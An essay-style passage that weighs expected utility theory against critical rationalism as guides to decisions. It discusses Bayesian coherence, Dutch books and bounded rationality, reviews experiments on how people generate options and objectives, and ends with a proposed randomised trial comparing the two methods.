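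Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, shows how easily choices can be made to fit expected utility theory. A man takes his umbrella on some days and leaves it at home on others. We can suppose that an umbrella in the rain or no umbrella in the sun is worth 1 to him, and anything else is worth 0. If we also assume that he thought rain 75% likely on every day he took the umbrella and 25% likely on every day he didn't, all his choices maximise expected utility. This holds even if he takes the umbrella only on Tuesdays and it hasn't rained for a year, because the construction doesn't use the actual weather.

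Bayes' rule governs how beliefs change, but on its own it does very little to prevent this. Suppose everyone in a large group has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. Each person sees a separate piece of evidence, and they all move to 0.9. They could all have followed Bayes' rule if they expected half the evidence to move people to 0.9 and the other half to move people to 0.1, and were wrong about the mixture. More generally, *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) proves that if the number of possibilities is finite and people start with some credence in each, any set of later beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating. Stricter tests require an extra assumption. For example, if the group knew how common each kind of evidence really was, their later credences would have to average 0.5.

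A reader in the LessWrong thread *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* replied that Albert's argument seems to apply only to subjective Bayesians, who allow any prior. Objective Bayesians, such as Jaynes, hold that rationality limits which priors people may start with. Their theory rules out more, but they have to defend those limits.

Another reply doesn't depend on objective priors. Once we fix a person's utilities and credences, their choices can break the rule. The architect in the earlier example thinks that another week's sketching has a 0.3 chance of bringing in £8,000 and would cost her £1,500. If she cares only about the money and stops anyway, she isn't maximising expected utility, and she can defend herself only by rejecting one of those figures. Zambrano makes the same point about observers, who can test the theory if they add assumptions about what the person wants or believes.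 For instance, if they know the person's preferences, they can rule out an act that does worse than some other act in every state. He compares this to philosophers' finding that a scientific theory's core assumptions can't be contradicted in isolation, so a follower of Popper has little reason to object to the added assumptions.

So Albert is right that an outsider who may choose the credences freely can make almost any decision look rational. The standard can still be useful to the person deciding, who can't simply choose what to believe and may discover that their plans don't fit their beliefs. But it can reveal only inconsistency. *Rationality of Belief* describes a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. If he acts accordingly, he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and because he gives the idea a probability of 1, no evidence can change his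 mind under Bayes' rule.

This weakens the inclusion argument, which relies on most people's experience that looking for options is worthwhile. MEU does not include that premise, so a man who believes that looking never works can neglect it and still maximise expected utility. To show him that he is wrong, we would need evidence about how often looking succeeds, and a critical rationalist could use the same evidence to criticise his habits.

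### Must anyone accept the standard?

Even if MEU excludes some choices, people may ask why they should avoid them. *Bayesian Rationality and Decision Making* (2003) criticizes Bayesians, who are otherwise strict about evidence, for relying on a priori reasoning when they recommend their own methods. In *Why Bayesian Rationality Is Empty, Perfect Rationality Doesn't Exist*, Albert (2009) argues that a theory of rationality should recommend itself, so that it is rational to be rational. He thinks that critical rationalism meets this demand and Bayesianism doesn't. But meeting it is not much of an achievement, because the claim that critical rationalism has survived criticism better than its rivals will impress only people who already judge theories by how well they survive criticism.

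Bayesians usually answer with the Dutch book argument, which Masrani explains before rejecting it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and a person is safe from one only if their credences that an event will happen and that it won't add up to 1. Someone whose credences are both 0.9 should be willing to pay $0.90 for a bet that pays $1.00 if the event happens, and another $0.90 for a bet that pays $1.00 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.80 and get back exactly $1.00. If both credences were 0.3, they would sell the two bets for $0.60 in total and have to pay out $1.00.

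Masrani traces the argument to a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that degrees of belief must behave like probabilities if we grant three assumptions:

- The strength of each belief is a real number.
- The strength of a belief in not-P depends only on the strength of the belief in P.
- The strength of a belief in "P and Q" depends only on the strength of the belief in Q and of the belief in P given Q.

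Masrani calls the first of these the credence assumption and declines to make it. It implies that people can compare the strength of any two beliefs, however unrelated. Kevin Van Horn, who wrote a guide to the theorem, acknowledges that this is controversial. Some Bayesians describe the rules of probability as laws of rationality, as binding as the laws of physics. Masrani answers that people can't escape a law of physics by dropping an assumption, as they can with the rules of probability.

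Mauricio had already given a reason to think that beliefs have something like numbers attached. He might feel a little more confident in one claim than in a second, and much more confident in a third, so his confidence seems to differ by larger and smaller amounts. This is plausible for claims he can compare, but it doesn't show that he can compare every pair of claims.

The Dutch book argument requires only the prices at which a person would bet, whatever they are thinking, so it doesn't depend on Cox's theorem. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point and invited Masrani to name the odds at which he would buy and sell bets on an event and on its opposite. The commenter wrote that Masrani would then find out, from the money he won or lost, whether the laws of probability depend on our assumptions.

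Masrani could safely accept the invitation without naming a single price. Suppose he would pay up to $0.30 for a bet that pays $1.00 if the event happens, but would sell the same bet only for $0.60 or more. He would then pay up to $0.40 for a bet that pays $1.00 if the event doesn't happen. If he bought both bets at those prices, he would spend $0.70 and be sure of getting $1.00, so nobody can use these prices to make a Dutch book against him. The argument therefore gives people a reason to avoid certain combinations of prices, but it doesn't show that they need an exact credence for everything.

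This freedom is a disadvantage when people have to act. If the man's credence that better work exists is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected utility of quitting is between 37 and 64, while staying is worth 50. He can refuse a bookmaker's bets, but on Monday morning he will either hand in his notice or not. The range may describe his uncertainty more accurately than the figure of 0.5 did, but it doesn't settle whether he should quit.

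Masrani also argues that accepting the supposed laws leads to paradoxes, such as the Pasadena game, a gamble with infinitely many possible gains and losses whose expected value depends on the order in which one adds them up. Someone who treats MEU as a tool can ignore the game, as Masrani does. If Mauricio holds that MEU is always the right standard, the game is an exception he has to address, though a small one because nobody could offer it.

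### Counting similar choosers

Mauricio tries to defend the standard without appealing to bookmakers. His argument from people exactly like the chooser replaces credences with something one could in principle count. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Against a perfect simulation of yourself you should cooperate, because it will do whatever you do. He infers that people should consider the results of a choice everywhere someone with the same information makes it.

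In his example, many such people are deciding whether to invest in Seoul. The investment will turn out well for half of them and badly for the other half, but none of them can tell which half they are in. Giving the two outcomes equal weight then means counting each person equally, which Mauricio does because he values them equally. He argues that this avoids relying on a hidden premise about probability. If the universe is infinite, every choice has infinitely many good and bad results, so he would compare the average value across space and time instead of the total.

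Even someone who accepts all this needs to know the proportions. Where people are completely ignorant, Mauricio suggests a half, because any outcome either happens or doesn't. But suppose the man has no idea whether he will find better work within a year, later than that, or never. By this rule each possibility gets 0.5. He would then pay $1.50 for three bets that are certain to return $1.00 in total, so the rule exposes him to a Dutch book.

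The equal weights in the September note would avoid the loss by giving each possibility a third. The man's credence that he will ever find better work is then two-thirds, but it would have been a half if he had distinguished only between "ever" and "never". Mauricio acknowledged that people might count in other ways and thought the alternatives looked contrived, but both of these divisions are natural. His argument may give people a reason to weigh outcomes by something, as he says, but it doesn't provide the weights when they have no information.

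### Can a standard guide people who can't apply it?

The settlement assumes that people can learn something from a standard that is too demanding to follow. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts this in *Against strong bayesianism*. Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal behind all good reasoning, including reasoning that only approximates it. Ngo compares this ideal to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that is just a huge table of inputs and responses. If the table listed the best action for anything that might happen in the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly for all that time. But nobody could learn much about thinking from it, because it only looks things up.

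According to Ngo, an ideal Bayesian is just as unlike a human thinker. It needs a hypothesis for every way the universe could be, and it has to simulate all of those universes to compare the hypotheses with the evidence. Because it starts with every possibility, it never has to think of a new option, so its behaviour contains no example of the activity that Masrani considers most important.

Ngo also imagines a conversation in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She offers to consider as many far-fetched hypotheses as she can, to work out her credences to more decimal places, and to stop making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from making them. Bob, who recommended the ideal to her, rejects each suggestion as impractical. Ngo argues that advice such as "start from base rates" would be just as useful, and better justified, if people defended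 each piece separately instead of appealing to a perfect reasoner.

Some readers of the essay disagreed. One compared the ideal to the Carnot engine, a theoretical description of the most efficient possible heat engine. The equations alone can't improve a car, but the reader thought a description of perfect reasoning could still serve as a target and help people work around their faults.

Another reader described working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, whose code many people had adjusted over the years. The reader realised that part of it was meant to combine a prior with evidence, as in Bayes' rule, and noticed that two exponents in the formula differed for no good reason. The company had set them using some of the same data it used to test them. It fixed the test and stopped adjusting the exponents separately, and the checker improved quite a bit. This is only one person's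 account, but it shows how people can use an ideal they can't meet to notice that something is wrong, as Mauricio recommended.

People don't meet the standard just because they roughly follow it. *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational* (2023) argues that models of the mind that rely on approximations can't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards. Someone whose credences in an event and its opposite add up to 0.95 is close to coherent, but a bookmaker can still take money from them.

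Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, instead asks for standards that allow for people's limits from the start. He works in the tradition of Herbert Simon, who wanted a conception of rationality that suits the information and computing power people actually have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Nobody ought to lift a five-ton boulder, because nobody can, and Thorstad thinks the same holds for reasoning that is beyond us. Reasoning that we can do may also take too much time or effort, just as it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train.

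Thorstad is inclined to think that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes these limits into account. If so, an unlimited reasoner is not the standard for human beings, and the simplest form of the settlement fails. But he leaves room for a weaker view, on which ideal and limited rationality are two compatible kinds of assessment.

Thorstad also distinguishes two uses of "ideal". Some philosophers describe the most perfect state people could reach and then ask how much of it we can expect of ordinary people. Thorstad prefers what he calls a normative standard, which directly judges particular beliefs or ways of thinking. An example is a requirement to use the most reliable method one has. MEU can work this way too, if it counts the time and effort that thinking takes and compares only methods the person could follow.

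Suppose the man will face many decisions like the one about his job. In half of them, a week's thought has a 0.3 chance of producing an option worth 80, and in the other half the chance is 0.05. The week's thought lowers the value of the outcome by 2, as before, and his best existing option is always worth 55.

| Habit | When the chance is 0.3 | When the chance is 0.05 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
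| Choose at once | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Always think for a week | 60.5 | 54.25 | 57.4 |
| Think for a week only when the chance is 0.3 | 60.5 | 55 | 57.75 |

The third habit is best if he can tell the two kinds of decision apart without losing any utility. If finding out which kind he faces lowers his utility by more than about 0.4 per decision, he should always think for a week, although half the time this does slightly more harm than good. Expected utility is the standard, and "always think for a week" is the procedure, which he can follow without calculating anything.

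This agrees with Thorstad, who defends simple rules of thumb partly because they often do nearly as well as more demanding methods and take much less effort. He adds that they sometimes do better, because a complicated rule can fit accidental features of past cases that won't recur. But every rule of thumb works well in some circumstances and badly in others, so one has to judge it by its results in the situations where people will use it.

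The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that there is no principled way to decide which limits excuse people. Thorstad suggests that only the fixed structure of a person's mind excuses them, such as how much they can hold in working memory, and that their beliefs and strategies are open to criticism. On this view, the man has an excuse for not considering fifty options at once, but not for a habit of never looking beyond the first two.

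This helps Mauricio with a difficulty in the inclusion argument. On Mullen's account of options, someone who never thinks of looking for more options doesn't have looking as an option, so he breaks no rule by choosing between the two he has. If we judge his way of thinking as well as his choice, we can say that he decided badly even though he picked the better of the two. But that criticism is correct only if a habit of looking for more options would have served him better on average, and neither theory can establish that without evidence of how people do when they try it.

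## Do people decide better when told to create and criticise options?

Mauricio conceded that critical rationalism is better than MEU at reminding people to look for new options. That is an advantage only if people who look make better decisions and criticism helps them more than a plain reminder would. Since about 1980, psychologists and management researchers have tested most parts of the advice to create and criticise options in experiments, though seldom with this dispute in mind.

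### How much people overlook

Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma asked students how the university could relieve its shortage of parking. They compared each student's suggestions with a larger tree of possible actions, which other people had rated for usefulness on a scale up to 100. The typical student came up with 11.2 actions. Only 4.4 of them had any positive value, and only two or three scored above 45. The tree contained 25 actions that did. These are some of the best:

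| Action | Rating | Students who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and local transit | 100 | 7% |
| Build a multi-storey car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Mark out more spaces for small cars | 60 | 7% |
| Build car parks around the town and run shuttles | 57.5 | 3% |
| Charge car-pools less for parking | 55 | 10% |

The student newspaper had been discussing the multi-storey car park, which probably explains why so many students thought of it. In a second series of studies, the researchers paid one group up to $1.00 for each good action and another group $0.50 for every action. Both groups still produced only two or three good ideas each. Engelmann and Gettys (1983) conclude in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* that substantial payments raised neither the number of ideas nor their quality.

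The comparison with 25 good actions is harsh. A university can do several things about parking at once, but the man who wants to leave his job can choose only one arrangement, so the best option on his list is what matters to him. If the university could take only one action, a student who thought of the multi-storey car park would have lost at most 22.5 points by overlooking the rest.

The students' own estimates are more important for the dispute between Masrani and Mauricio. When the researchers asked them how many good solutions they had missed, the median answers were between 2.5 and 3, but the students had missed more than 20. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which people don't notice they have.

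If the man makes this error and underestimates how much there is to find, he may put the chance that a week's thought will succeed below the break-even point of 8%, quit today and still satisfy MEU. Masrani's rule of spending more effort on more important decisions ignores the chance of success. That was a fault in the case of the incurable illness, but it is an advantage here because people may judge importance better than they judge what they have overlooked.

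But the man also needs a way to find the options he has missed. In another of the Oklahoma experiments, people returned to a problem after a week. They rarely saw it differently, and most of their new ideas were variations on the old ones. A week's thought may therefore achieve less than the invented figure of 0.3 implies, unless he spends the week doing something new.

Some kinds of help did work. People given general strategies for dealing with a shortage could turn them into specific actions. People given specific actions as hints were much worse at seeing the general strategy and finding other ways to apply it. Training in how to analyse and define a problem also led people to cover more of the general strategies. This supports the critical rationalists' advice to start by asking what the problem is, though any decision analyst would say the same.

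Some people need less help than others. Graduate students in psychology did much better than undergraduates, even on a problem outside their field. They also scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up alternative uses for things, so general inventiveness may matter more than expertise.

People also overlook options they already know about. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Shane Frederick and colleagues asked students whether they would buy a video for $14.99. When the alternative was described only as not buying it, 75% said they would buy. When the description added that they could keep the money for other purchases, which they already knew, 55% said so. A short reminder can evidently change many people's decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that those who kept their money chose better.

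Paul Nutt, who spent decades studying decisions in organisations, found that managers often took up a single idea early, and that they succeeded more often when they considered several. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) also cites his finding that firms often judge their strategies by too few criteria and decide better with more. But Nutt was observing what managers chose to do, and those who had time to consider several alternatives may also have had more money or easier problems.

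### Starting from objectives

Decision analysts help clients apply expected utility theory to real decisions, so they first need a list of options. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of the field, said he wanted to "duck" the problem of explaining how people structure a decision, according to Gettys. Ralph Keeney, who wrote a standard textbook with Raiffa, took up the problem.

Keeney's method, value-focused thinking, is to first define the decision, then identify all the objectives it should achieve, and then create alternatives (Keeney, 2021). Selart and Johansen, in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, contrast this with alternative-focused thinking, in which people choose whichever available alternative seems to fit best.

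The man with the tiring job would start by listing what he wants, such as rest, an income and the company of colleagues he likes. He would then ask what would achieve each objective separately. For rest, he might think of a leave of absence, and to stay with his colleagues, a different role in the same office. He could come up with both options before finding any fault with quitting or staying.

The method is only as good as the list of objectives. Bond and colleagues tested how complete such lists are in three studies of business students. The first two were about choosing a business school, which the students had already done, and the third about choosing a summer internship, which they were doing at the time. The students wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked the ones they had already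 thought of.

| | Full-time students | Executive students | Students choosing an internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Thought of unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

On average, people missed slightly more than half of their objectives. In the second study, they ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. For 35% of them, the most important objective was one they had missed. The students choosing an internship had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, but their lists were no more complete. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

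People can easily agree that something matters when they see it on a list. To check for this, the researchers added an objective to the third study that no student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't just approving of everything. A bigger problem is that many of the objectives overlap. The internship list included a prestigious position, a respected company and a better CV. Someone who thought of only one of these might well have chosen the same internship, and the studies didn't test whether a fuller list changed anyone's choice.

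Objectives can help people create options as well as compare them. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first study, participants identified less than half of their alternatives, and the ones they overlooked were on average as good as those they identified. In the other four, using objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of alternatives.

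A simple model shows how much overlooked options could be worth if they are as good on average as the ones already considered. Suppose the values of options are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each option's value is independent of the others. The best of n options is then worth 100 × n ÷ (n + 1) on average. Going from four options to eight raises this average from 80 to about 89, and going from eight to sixteen adds only about 5 more. These gains depend on recognising the best option, because someone who picks at random gets 50 on average however many options they have.

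Keeney's prompts seem to help both beginners and experienced people. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* finds that experience and prompting with objectives each improve the quality of alternatives, and that prompting works regardless of experience. The improvement comes partly from considering more objectives while creating the alternatives.

A defender of MEU can recommend Keeney's method without borrowing anything from Popper, because the objectives are the same considerations that later go into a utility function. The method also answers the complaint that an expected utility doesn't show what a better option would need, because people use the separate considerations before adding them up.

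Decision analysts can also deal with Forrester's complaint about fixed goals. Bond and colleagues distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which people want because they lead to something else. One student may want to learn more because she enjoys it, and another only because it will raise his salary. Someone who wants breakfast only to avoid being hungry can drop that goal if he wakes up without an appetite.

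Critical rationalists can still claim that criticism does some of what listing objectives does. "You would still be worn out" means that staying would not give the man rest, so a criticism and an objective can contain the same information. He can list "rest" before he has any options, though, whereas he can't criticise an option until he has thought of it. On the other hand, imagining his last day at work may make him realise how much he would miss his colleagues, whose company he might not have listed as an objective.

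A follow-up study, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), comes closer to testing criticism. It compared several ways of getting people to list more objectives. Telling people to do better worked best when the researchers also warned them that important objectives were missing. Both this combination and giving people the names of categories to think about increased the number of objectives without affecting their quality. Sample objectives helped less.

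"Something important is missing" is a criticism, and it seems to have helped even though it didn't identify what was missing. But people also learned from it that there was more to find. A defender of MEU would expect them to search harder once they believed that, especially since the Oklahoma students had badly underestimated how much they had missed.

### Inviting criticism

Standard brainstorming conflicts with Masrani's advice, because it tells people not to criticise one another's ideas. The usual reason for this rule is that people who fear criticism keep their ideas to themselves. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested the opposite instruction on 52 groups in California and 39 in Paris. Each group had five members, one of whom only took notes. The groups had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion in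 their area.

Some groups received no further instructions. The researchers told the others that the best way to find good solutions is to come up with many and that they should say whatever came to mind. They then told half of these groups not to criticise, and the other half to debate and even criticise each other's ideas. Afterwards, each person wrote down any ideas they had kept to themselves or had only just thought of.

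| | No further instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group, United States | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Ideas per group, France | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Total ideas per person, both countries | 5.79 | 6.85 | 7.44 |

The last row shows each person's own later ideas plus a quarter of their group's ideas. In both countries, the groups told to debate had significantly more ideas than those given no further instructions. But the debate groups were also advised to produce many ideas and speak freely, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of criticism.

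The difference in ideas per group between the second and third columns was not statistically significant in either country or in both combined. The difference in total ideas per person was significant across both countries combined. But that analysis counted group members as separate cases even though they shared the same group score, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The safest conclusion is that inviting criticism didn't reduce the number of ideas, which casts doubt on the usual brainstorming rule against criticism.

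It is also unclear whether criticism produced the extra ideas. Nemeth and colleagues counted ideas but not criticisms, and they suggest that permission to criticise may have made people feel freer to speak. They prefer the explanation that conflicting views stimulate thought, which is closer to Masrani's, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. They also didn't measure how good the ideas were or what anyone would have decided.

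Their review of earlier research describes a 2001 study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which a norm of being critical improved groups' decisions, while a norm of consensus didn't. The critical groups put more value on information that only some members had. This supports asking other people for criticism, since they may know something the decision-maker doesn't.

People can also appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to attack a proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people generally did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. But Nemeth and colleagues report from their own experiments that acting out disagreement stimulates creative thought less than real disagreement does. These findings could both be right, since finding a fault in a plan is a different task from inventing another plan. The friend who asks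 a colleague to argue against quitting may learn what is wrong with quitting without learning what else to do.

Talking to other people can also make it harder to think of ideas. In the Oklahoma parking studies, pairs who discussed the problem did not do significantly better than one person working alone, and they did worse than two people who worked separately and then combined their lists. Gettys also describes pairs who exchanged ideas through a computer, each believing the other's ideas came from a program. They produced 41% more actions than two people working separately, but about two-thirds of the extra ones were minor variations and made little difference to the quality of the list. It therefore seems sensible to think up options alone at first and then criticise them with other people.

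### Stating and testing hypotheses

The closest thing to a trial of Popper's method in practical life is an experiment with new businesses. For *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues randomly assigned 116 Italian start-ups to two versions of a training course. Both versions taught founders how to study their market, but one also taught them to work like scientists: to set out a theory of why customers would want their product, derive hypotheses from it and test them. Founders who took that version earned more on average and were more likely to switch to a different business idea.

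In 2024 Camuffo and co-authors published a larger replication combining four trials and 759 firms. Founders with the scientific training were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to make a few major changes to it, while other founders more often made none or kept making them.

These trials improve on the laboratory studies because the decisions were real and the control group also received training. The results also fit Masrani's account of how criticism leads to new options. For example, a founder who finds out that restaurants don't want her booking software may learn in the process that they struggle to find staff, and build something for that instead.

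But expected utility theory can explain the results equally well, since testing a hypothesis provides information that can change what someone does. Camuffo and his colleagues think the training helps founders judge more accurately what an idea is worth, so they make fewer mistakes about which ideas to pursue. A founder can follow the same steps to refute a theory or to estimate more accurately how likely her business is to succeed. Nobody in the control group learned to calculate expected utilities, so the trials are evidence that testing assumptions helps, but they don't show which theory explains why.

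### When the first idea is usually best

Looking for more options can also lead to worse decisions. In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players scenes from matches, stopping each one when the player with the ball had to act. The players watching named the first option that came to mind, listed any others, and then chose the one they thought best. Their first options tended to be better than their later ones, and some players replaced a good first option with a worse one.

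This seems to contradict Siebert and Keeney's finding that the alternatives people overlooked were as good as the ones they identified, probably because the decisions were different. A handball player who has seen thousands of attacks remembers what usually works and has no time to compare ten passes. Siebert and Keeney limit their finding to decisions in which the full set of good alternatives isn't obvious. Gettys likewise studied what he calls ill-defined problems, which are usually not routine and have no standard procedure. Most people resign from a job only a few times, so the man's decision is more like the students' parking problem than a handball player's choice of pass.

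Some decisions fall in between. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness at once and have a good first treatment in mind, but the patient may have an unusual objective, such as being well enough to travel next month. Asking about objectives can show that the case is less routine than it looks, and it takes much less time than listing every treatment.

### How to compare the two methods

None of these studies compares a critical-rationalist method with an expected-utility method. Most compare some form of help with no help, or one instruction with another. Few follow people long enough to find out how their decisions turned out.

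A direct comparison of the two theories would have to test creating options separately from choosing between them, because either theory could be better at one and worse at the other. Suppose researchers recruited 800 people who had to decide within a month whether to leave their jobs. Everyone would get the same reminder to look for alternatives, two hours to think and the same amount of help from an interviewer. The researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups of 200.

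| | Choose by calculating expected utility | Choose by rejecting options that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Create options from a list of objectives | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Create options by criticising existing ones | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Group 1 would use something like Keeney's method and group 4 something like Masrani's. Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 would show which way of creating options works better, and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 would show which way of choosing between them does.

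Each comparison would have 400 people on each side. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires about 16 ÷ d² people on each side, so 400 is enough to detect a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require 1,600. The three studies of missing objectives had between 28 and 70 people each, which was enough to show a very large gap but would be far too few for this trial.

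The trial would also need a fifth group that received only the reminder and the two hours. If that group did as well as the others, Mauricio's concession would be the most important point in the dispute, because neither method would have added to the benefit of the reminder. A sixth group, given the two hours but no reminder, would show whether the reminder helped.

Independent judges could rate the options without knowing which method had produced them. A year later, the researchers could ask participants about their income, health and free time. They shouldn't rely only on how satisfied participants were with their decisions, since someone who thought of eight options has more to regret than someone who thought of two.

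The two sides might still disagree about what counts as success. Under MEU, the best method is the one with the best average result, if the researchers can measure how much each person values what they got. Temple would want to know how many people achieved the purpose they started with. The researchers could record both by asking everyone beforehand what they needed from the decision and how much of one thing they would give up for another. One method might produce a better average while the other left fewer people without what they needed. Someone choosing between the methods would then face the same kind of decision as the patient with two treatments.
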